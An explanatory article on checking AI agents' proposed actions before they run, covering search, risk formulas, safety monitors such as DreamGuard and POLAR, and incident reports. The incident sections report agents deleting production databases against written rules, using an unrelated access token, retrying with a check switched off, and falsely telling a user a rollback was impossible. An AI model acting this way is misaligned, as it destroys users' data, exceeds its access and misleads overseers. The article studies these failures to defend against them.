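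Websites don't have a general undo button, and the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed, so the harness returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole site and replaying the actions that led there. Koh and colleagues could do this because they used VisualWebArena and WebArena, benchmarks that run on private copies of shopping, forum and similar sites. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on 910 VisualWebArena tasks, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on 812 WebArena tasks, but it could need up to 20 times as many model calls.

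The quality of the scores limited how much search helped. On 200 of the tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% when the harness used a single score for each page, and 37.0% when it averaged 20 scores for each page. With a perfect scorer, the agent succeeded 43.5% of the time.

Gu and colleagues compared both methods with an agent that acts immediately, using GPT-4o throughout. The times are averages for shopping tasks on VisualWebArena.

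| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 88 seconds |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179 seconds |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not tested | Not tested | 786 seconds |

Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live because both use real websites, which researchers can't reset. The samples are also small, and the gain from look-ahead on Mind2Web-Live is about five of 104 tasks. The success rates are far below those of current agents, so the comparison is more useful for judging the relative resources each method needs than for judging how well an agent works today.

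On a live system, tree search doesn't evaluate the actions it tries, because each one runs before the scorer scores its result. If one of the five candidates places an order, the order goes through whatever its score. Koh and colleagues recognize this and propose a classifier that would predict which actions are destructive and keep the search from trying them. Using that classifier would count as evaluating the actions. The same search would be safe without the classifier on a disposable copy of a server, provided the copy couldn't send emails, make payments or reach the original files.

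### Why a scorer needs different candidates

A scorer can only choose among the actions it receives. If the harness draws six candidates at temperature 0, it gets the same action six times (apart from rounding differences), so the scores don't affect which action runs.

The first temperature example, where listing the files was the least likely of the three commands, shows how much variety matters. Suppose a perfect scorer always picks listing when it is available. If one draw produces listing with probability q, six draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁶.

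| Temperature | Listing in one draw | Listing among six draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 1 | 9% | 43% |
| 2 | 19% | 71% |

In a plain loop at temperature 2, the agent would list the files only 19% of the time. The scorer raises this to 71% because the unwanted draws never run. If the temperature kept rising, all six candidates would eventually be nonsense, because real models have thousands of poor continuations.

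Reflective Test-Time Planning, the robot-planning system in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (February 2026), shows both effects. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to fit objects into the compartments of a cupboard. A language model proposes several actions, a second copy of the model scores each from 0 to 100 with a written explanation, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The share of objects fitted into a compartment rose from 52.6% at temperature 0 to the peak of 60.0% mentioned earlier, then fell to 49.5% at 1.75 and 47.0% at 2.0.

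The number of candidates had a similar effect. The rate was 53.0% with one candidate, 60.0% with six and 58.8% with ten. Koh and colleagues' web agent also did better with more candidates. When it searched one step deep, it succeeded on 26.0% of tasks with three candidates per page and 32.0% with five.

Candidates can also be worded differently but have the same effect, like the three deletion commands in the section on temperature, so it doesn't matter which one the scorer picks. Where the provider fixes the temperature, developers can ask the model for several actions with different effects, or have the harness add a safe option, such as asking the user.

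Variety is useless if the scorer can't tell good candidates from bad ones. After each action, Reflective Test-Time Planning also reviews what happened and uses the results to retrain both the scorer and the model that proposes actions. Removing parts of the system shows how much depends on this:

| Version | Objects fitted into a compartment |
|---|---|
| No scoring and no learning | 44.5% |
| Scoring only | 45.2% |
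| Learning only | 53.5% |
| Both | 60.2% |

Scoring added less than one percentage point on its own, but nearly seven when the system also learned from its results. The full system took about three times as long per step as the version with neither scoring nor learning, and it still put only 25.3% of the objects into their intended compartments.

This scorer improved by learning from its own mistakes. That works when mistakes do little harm, as when a robot tries to put a box in a cupboard that is too small. An agent on a live server can't safely delete backups to learn which ones are needed, so a scorer for destructive commands would have to learn from simulations, disposable copies or records of past accidents.

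## What an explicit estimate of cost and risk adds

SayCan and WebDreamer rate an action by how much progress it would make. To weigh possible losses as well, a harness needs four numbers for each proposed action: the benefit B if nothing goes wrong, the loss L if the action does harm, the probability p of that harm, and the cost c of acting, such as fees, tokens or waiting time. The expected value of running the action is

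```
value = (1 − p) · B − p · L − c
```

The harness runs the action only if this value is positive and higher than the value of every alternative.

### The disk-space example in numbers

Suppose freeing 38 GB is worth 10 points to the company. There is a 5% chance that the old backups folder holds the only copy of something important, and losing it would do 1,000 points of harm. Clearing the package cache frees less space, but very little can go wrong. These numbers are invented, and c is close enough to zero to ignore.

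| Action | B | L | p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backups | 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 |
| Clear the package cache | 6 | 20 | 0.1% | 5.99 − 0.02 = 5.97 |

The agent should clear the cache, even though deletion would turn out better 19 times out of 20.

Setting the value to zero gives the break-even probability of harm, p = (B − c) / (B + L). For the deletion this is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Deletion is better than doing nothing if the chance of harm is below that, but it is better than clearing the cache only if the chance is below 0.4%.

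The formula doesn't use the model's own probability for each command. In the first temperature example, the model gave deletion a probability of 67%, but the result would be the same if it had given 1%. The model's probabilities determine which actions the harness compares, and the harness then uses the four numbers to choose which one to run.

### The value of looking first

The agent could also find out whether another copy exists before it decides. Suppose this check costs 0.1 points and always gives the right answer. In 95% of cases the agent finds another copy, deletes the folder and gains 10. In the other 5% it clears the cache instead and gains 5.97:

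```
0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · 5.97 − 0.1 = 9.70
```

Looking first is therefore the best of the three options. Listing the folder may not be enough, since the agent might also have to search the backup server. The check raises the expected result from 5.97 to 9.80 before its cost is subtracted. Decision theorists call this difference of about 3.8 points the value of information, and the agent should make the check if it costs less than that. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same measure, which dates from the 1960s, to questions that an agent might ask its user.

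Information is useful only if it could change the decision. If the agent would clear the cache whatever it found, the check would waste 0.1 points. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how agents question people, defines a good agent as one that finds the few facts its decision depends on instead of asking about everything.

The check also has to be reliable. If it wrongly reported another copy in more than about 7% of cases where none exists, the agent would do better to skip the check and clear the cache.

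Language models can reason this way, but they seem to need the probabilities in the prompt. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a game with three boxes and one prize. The model could pick a box at once or look inside one first, and every look reduced the prize by a known factor. The model followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't given each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when the prompt included those probabilities.

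Ding and colleagues then set a more realistic task, in which the model had to read a data file whose name only hinted at its format. The model could test one feature of the format first or run its code and see what happened. Without estimated probabilities for the format, it always tested something first, even when running the code had the lower cost. Reinforcement learning on the task didn't change this. When the model received the estimates, it adjusted to the costs, but training with them improved the final score by only 3.5% over training without them.

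Looking can do harm. When someone opens a message, for example, the sender may get a read receipt. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests an extreme case, using stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time, but can't change anything it has read about. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the one record it should have avoided in 56% of runs. It succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 91% for the best strategy. When every record carried a note that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rate of harmful reads fell to 1%. But looking is nearly always safe for a disk-cleaning agent, so a habit of looking first would serve it well.

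### How small risks add up

A risk that seems negligible for one action can be large for an agent that takes thousands. If each action has an independent probability p of doing harm, the probability of at least one harm in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of actions | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

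An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per request may take 1,000 actions in a day. Keeping the chance of any harm over those 1,000 actions below 1% would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per action.

A harness that uses a fixed limit, such as refusing any command with a risk above 1%, can allow actions that do more harm than good on average. An action with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 points passes that limit. If it saves the user only half a point, its expected value is about −0.5, and 1,000 such actions would lose the company about 500 points on average. A harness that calculates expected value would reject the action because the expected loss of 1 point is larger than the half-point benefit.

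In practice, the risks of separate actions are often not independent. If an agent has misunderstood which folders matter, the same mistake can affect every server it cleans. At the extreme, a 0.1% risk per action could mean a 99.9% chance that no action causes harm and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 actions cause harm. The average number of harmful actions is still one, the same as if the risks were independent, but a company that could recover from losing one server might not survive losing them all.

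### Money, tokens and runs that don't end

The cost c is usually small for a single action, but it grows during a run because the harness sends the whole context again on every pass. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 passes contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the harness sends about 5 million in total. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that input tokens still make up most of the cost of coding agents.

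The cost is also hard to predict. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), token use varied by a factor of 1.34 across repeated runs of identical coding tasks. Replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem increased token use by 29.7%.

Runs cost the most when an agent keeps trying something that can't work. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial-services provider came across a corrupted record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the software company Maxio lost $1,000 this way in one weekend.

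Each call in the accounting case cost about $3.30, which might well seem worth paying to fix a record. A harness could have stopped the run by lowering its estimated chance of success after every failure. Under one standard estimate, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2). If fixing the record were worth $100, another attempt would stop being worthwhile after 29 failures, when the agent would have spent less than $100.

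A fixed spending limit is cruder but needs no estimate. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent separate budgets for tool calls and output tokens and reduces them after every step. Developers can also set limits with the model provider, but Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) warns that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people, and that requests still go through unless the developer has also turned on the hard limit.

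Ordinary code has to enforce the budget limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents that paid for each tool call frequently exceeded their budgets, and reporting the costs in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. Auto-GPT's statement that every command has a cost was the same kind of prompt instruction.

#### Whether a model can tell that it should stop

A hard limit can end a run just before it succeeds, and it lets a hopeless run continue until the money runs out. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether models could do better by estimating their own remaining costs. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software bugs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model to give a range for how much more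 it would need or to declare the task impossible.

All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible over 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

These late warnings could still save money. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on B, the value of a finished task. Suppose 40% of runs fail, a failed run costs $5, and early stopping halves that cost but lowers the success rate by three points. Early stopping then saves an average of $1 per run. The lost successes cost an average of 60 cents per run if a finished task is worth $20, and $3 if it is worth $100.

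Lin, Wang and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal budget (the tokens it uses) from its external budget (the money, time and stock that its actions commit). A token limit covers only the internal budget, so it does not protect the backups.

### Estimating whether an action can be undone

L is much smaller if someone can reverse the action. The harness can always remove text from the model's context, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but it can reverse only some changes to the outside world. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent moved the old backups to another disk instead of deleting them. If someone needed them, the loss might be 5 points, for the work of bringing them back, instead of 1,000. With p still at 5%, the value of the action would be 9.25, nearly as high as the value of looking first.

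Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check based on this idea. For every tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how another tool could reverse it. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches these notes for a way back and gives it a score:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | Up to 1 |
| A tool reverses it, but only under a certain condition | Up to 1 if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
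| A tool makes up for part of it, at a loss such as a fee | Reduced according to the loss |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

If undoing the call takes several steps, the lowest score counts. The harness refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of those eight were for the airline, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. For the shop, only one model's score improved, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

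Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept only the notes about exact reversals. No airline tool had such a note, so the harness refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weaker agents may do better on these tasks when they can't change bookings. The benchmark also measures completed tasks, so POLAR could have prevented losses that the scores don't show.

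In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders. Nobody can fully undo a return, but a customer who asks for one usually wants it. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the lower scores. In the formula, POLAR estimates something close to L but leaves out B and p, so it is too strict wherever irreversible actions are a normal part of the job.

### Predicting a hazard before it happens

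*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates p instead. The method is aimed particularly at harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and later create a public link to its folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential file. Adding up a separate risk for each step would miss this.

For each proposed action, DreamGuard works as follows:

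1. A small language model converts the text of the latest step into a list of numbers.
2. A neural network combines these numbers with a fixed-size summary of the run so far, and predicts what the summary will be after the proposed action.
3. From this prediction, one part of the network estimates the risk of immediate harm and another estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.
4. The harness blocks the action if the immediate risk is above one threshold, and holds it if the combined risk is above another.

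The researchers set both thresholds so that only a chosen share of safe runs would trigger an alarm. On new runs from the collection used for training, DreamGuard raised an alarm in 96.3% of the dangerous runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of the dangerous runs and raised false alarms in 9.8% to 29.4% of the safe ones. A company would therefore need to reset the thresholds using records of its own agents. When DreamGuard checked a GPT-5.1 agent's actions as the agent worked, the safety rate was 72.92% and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness.

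Memory of the earlier steps was important. On one benchmark, removing the network that summarizes the run raised false alarms from 9.8% to 73.7%.

DreamGuard does not estimate L, the size of the loss. It would treat a 3% chance of losing a draft the same as a 3% chance of losing the company's last backup, although the formula might allow the first risk and would rule out the second.

### Combining success, cost and harm in one score

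Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, put all the parts together in a controller called SURE-Act. At each step it chooses among four kinds of action: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. It picks the kind with the highest score:

```
score = chance of success − λ · interaction cost − η · chance of a critical error
```

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. The weights λ and η determine how heavily cost and harm count. The agent's own model then writes the actual question or tool call.

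To train the controller, Liu and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 points, made the agent take a different available kind of action in each copy, and let it finish the task from there, which produced 3,115 outcomes. The outcomes were noisy. When the researchers repeated the process three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points they could compare.

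The controller improved average task scores by 0.02 to 0.06 on unfamiliar tasks, but critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation that counted them. The weights may be part of the reason. In the training settings Liu and colleagues list for one comparison, λ and η are both 1, so an unauthorized irreversible action carries no larger penalty than failing the task. In the disk-space example, by contrast, the loss is 100 times the benefit. A harness that uses the formula with a low weight on harm will allow more harm in order to finish a few more tasks.

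Overruling the agent too often also hurt performance. When the controller chose the kind of action throughout a run, it intervened at 93% of the steps and the task score fell by 0.07. The version that improved the score handed control back to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row.

### Whether agents already respond to risk

Explicit estimates would add little if models already became more careful as the stakes rose. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AURA-Eval*, using 157 records of agents in risky situations. They cut each record off just before an important decision and changed one feature of the situation, such as how many people the action would affect, whether anyone could undo it, or whether somebody would review it before it took effect. They asked 20 models for the next step, and a panel of three of these models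 judged whether that step was safe. Replacing any judge made by the same company as the tested model changed the share of steps judged safe by at most two percentage points. A larger panel of five models agreed with people in about 79% of a sample of cases.

The strongest models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when they could do what the user asked without causing harm, and in 27% to 40% of cases when they couldn't and the right response was to stop, ask or suggest something else. General open-weight models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of the cases where the request couldn't be carried out safely.

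Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe when the review was removed and nobody would check the action first. Under the formula, the agent should become more careful without a review, because a mistake is more likely to take effect. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company went ahead once the user had approved it in advance and become unavailable. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between draws, but only 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe when the situation was changed to affect more people.

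Models that described the risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the possible consequences. This fits the gap between knowing and doing described earlier, and is a reason to have the harness, rather than the model, apply the estimate.

### Objections to the estimates

Numbers like L = 1,000 in the disk-space example are invented, but the decision doesn't depend on their exact values. With a 5% chance of harm, deletion is a bad idea for any loss above 190 points, so the company only needs to know whether losing its last backup would be more than 19 times as bad as freeing the space would be good. A plain loop also assumes a value, since running every command amounts to treating p · L as zero.

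The formula needs only a rough probability for one command that the model has already written. This answers a more radical objection, that nobody can estimate an agent's risk in advance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a certain action is equivalent to the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve this problem in every case, but the proof rules out only a perfect predictor for all possible agents.

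The probability of a rare harm is harder to estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with average calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That is impressive for success rates, but the decision about the backups depends on whether p is above or below 1%, so an error of two points could reverse it. Records of past actions help only if there are many. It takes about 300 deletions without any harm to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

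#### Overconfident models

Models also tend to be overconfident about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate whether finished fixes for 100 software problems were correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
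| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the models to look for bugs first made their estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the original estimates worked even better, reducing the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't separate good fixes from bad ones. The model's original estimates ranked a good fix above a bad one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After rescaling, most fixes would get an estimate close to the average, which would be well calibrated but not much help in deciding which ones to accept.

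Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small Qwen model state, after every action, its chance of completing a household task. Training rewarded each estimate with 1 − (s − y)², where s is the stated chance and y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for saying 30% and 0.43 for saying 90%. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

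The same reward would be less useful for rare harms. If the true chance of harm is 1%, a model that estimates 0% receives on average only 0.0001 less reward than one that estimates 1%, although whether the agent should delete the backups depends on which estimate is right. A developer would have to give harmful cases more weight in training.

Models may be better at comparing actions than at giving exact probabilities. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents received advice and rated the suggested action from −1 to 1, averaging 0.54 when the advice was helpful and −0.47 when it was harmful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they are used as probabilities. A harness could use such a ranking to choose which commands to check more closely.

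#### Delay and refused work

The delay depends on what makes the estimate. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per call, or 7.5 seconds for a run of 300 calls. GuardAgent, which has a language model reason about every action, averaged about 6.3 seconds per call in the same tests, or about half an hour for a run of that length.

False alarms are a more serious problem because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check performs as DreamGuard did on the benchmark where its false alarm rate was highest, catching 77% of dangerous runs and stopping 29.4% of safe ones. It would then stop about 380 safe runs for every dangerous run it stopped.

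Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the harness cancels the task, each of the 380 false alarms loses a benefit of 10 points, so the company gives up about 3,800 points to prevent a loss of 1,000. If the harness instead looks for another copy of the folder, each false alarm loses 0.1 points, for a total of 38.

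## What has happened when proposed actions ran unchecked

The old backups folder is an invented example, but agents have deleted real data in much the same way. For three incidents, the people affected published enough detail to trace how the request led to the command. In each, an agent deleted data from a production database, the live one that users depend on.

### Replit, July 2025

The coding service Replit has an agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran `npm run db:push`, according to heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. A command with this name usually changes a database's tables to match the program's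 code, which can erase their contents.

The agent deleted 1,206 real executive records and more than 1,196 real company profiles from a demo app, according to SaaStr.

The rules against such a command existed only as text. A file in the project contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. These instructions could make the command less likely, but they couldn't block it. According to SaaStr, Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

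The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which already stated that a rollback covers database changes, but the agent had no access to it. Lemkin recovered the data himself, though heise reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

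At the time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began giving each app separate development and production databases. With that separation, the same command would have damaged a test copy instead. Replit also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

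### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, describes his incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog Alexey On Data. He was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages.

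The deletion took four steps:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers as missing and began to create new ones. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent.
2. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
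4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found that logical and let it continue.

The command deleted everything listed in the state file, including the database with two and a half years of students' work. One table held 1,943,200 rows. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

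Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. The agent destroyed the platform only after the old state file was back, because Terraform used that file to determine what to delete.

Grigorev was watching this run and had already stopped it once. But the announcement he read gave a command and a plausible reason for it but did not list what the command would delete. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation. The list would have included the production database, and he had caught the earlier mistake by reading this kind of list.

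Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects apart, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting agents run them. Every night, an automatic job restores the latest backup to check that it works.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, lost his database and about 30 hours later published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

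The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the live system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway this request, shown here without the surrounding web address:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
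```

A volume is the storage that holds a database. The request was well formed and the token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the production volume at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but this safeguard didn't apply when a program sent the same request directly.

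The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and complains that every Railway token gives full control. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and this token covered the entire account. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could delete a production volume, which the task didn't require.

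They also describe the damage at different times. When Crane wrote, his newest usable backup was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, and he had spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Reports based only on Crane's post therefore describe the data loss as permanent, although it lasted days.

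Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to the backups. An agent could still send the same request, but someone would have two days to reverse it.

#### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Such replies are weak evidence of why an agent acted, though news reports often present them as confessions. The model writes them after the event in answer to an accusing question, and a remorseful explanation is a very likely reply to such a question.

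The PocketOS reply better supports the narrower claim that the model had the relevant knowledge in some form, since it could quote the rule and recognize that the deletion broke it. Tang and colleagues measured the same gap between knowing and doing in simulations.

### Reports with gaps

According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, but the post has since disappeared. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to notice and intervene.

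In October the makers of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its release. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. Both explanations could be right, since somebody would have had to give the agent that access. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage.

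Newer models appear in such reports too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. The same site's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. Neither request sounds dangerous, so a harness that screened requests instead of commands for risk would probably have let both through.

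### Overeager acts and honest mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents with the company's agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change the structure of a database, on a production system.

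Anthropic calls these acts overeager. The agent understands the goal and tries to reach it, but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved. The company also gives several examples adapted from the log:

| Situation | What the agent did | What it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to clean up old branches | Tried to delete branches on the shared server | Whether the user meant only local ones |
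| The user said "cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Whose job it was |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings files for other tokens | Whether it had permission to use them |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside website | Whether the script was confidential |
| A check failed before a release | Tried again with the check switched off | Whether this could harm shared systems |

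Anthropic distinguishes overeager acts from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, the agent may assume that a resource is only for testing when other people also use it. Anthropic says dangerous actions can also occur when an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, or when the model pursues a goal of its own, though it says it doesn't currently see the latter in practice.

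The distinction between overeagerness and honest mistakes is useful, but the two can overlap. If the agent's later explanation is right, the PocketOS deletion was both, because nobody had requested it and the agent thought it would affect only staging. Grigorev, however, had asked for a deletion, and the agent was wrong about what the command would delete.

The two kinds of error need different checks. A reviewer could catch an overeager act by comparing the command with the request, since a routine staging task doesn't require deleting a volume. That comparison would help much less with `terraform destroy`, because the user wanted things deleted. The reviewer would have had to open the state file and see that it listed the course platform.

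### Four causes of a lasting loss

In each incident, the model proposed a harmful command, nobody judged its effects before it ran, and the agent had enough access to do damage. Whether the damage lasted depended on the backups. Blaming only the model or only the user overlooks the other causes.

| Incident | Bad proposal | Evaluation | Access | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed the database during a freeze | None, only written rules | Testing and live use shared one database | A rollback worked, though the agent denied it |
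| DataTalks.Club | Destroyed everything in the wrong state file | The owner read the plan but not its effects | Full control of production | Snapshots vanished too, but AWS found one |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | None, only written rules | A token for the whole account | Backups seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data |

We can write the chance that one action causes a lasting loss as a product:

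```
P(lasting loss) = P(harmful proposal)
                × P(no evaluation stops it)
                × P(access allows it)
                × P(nobody can restore the data)
```

Each factor after the first is a probability given that everything before it has gone wrong. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and each of the other three safeguards fails one time in ten. One proposal in a million then causes a lasting loss. A plain loop removes the second safeguard, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. If the loop's access also extends to the backups, the last factor approaches 1 and the figure rises to one in 10,000.

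Something close to that last step happened at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Both companies had automatic backups, but the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups or hid them from their owners. Backups give little protection against an agent that can delete them with the same command as the database. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` can't delete them.

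A better model reduces only the first factor, and its developers can't be sure by how much. Narrower access and separate backups work whatever the model proposes and also protect against people's mistakes. Evaluation is still necessary, because some tasks require dangerous access, and a backup can't recall an email or make a leaked token secret again.

#### Rules in the prompt

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both broke written rules. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed that case to a critical bug in the code meant to enforce its planning mode. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the software that carries out the action has to enforce them.

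The cases support him in that they show written rules sometimes fail, but they don't show how often rules work, because people rarely write about the times an agent followed one. The safety reminder that Tang and colleagues tested helped a good deal, but it failed far too often to be the only safeguard on a production database.

Abdelwahab instead attributes the PocketOS deletion to ordinary next-word prediction. The incident can't confirm this, because a habit learned from text would produce the same request as one learned in later training.

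### Why incidents don't give a rate

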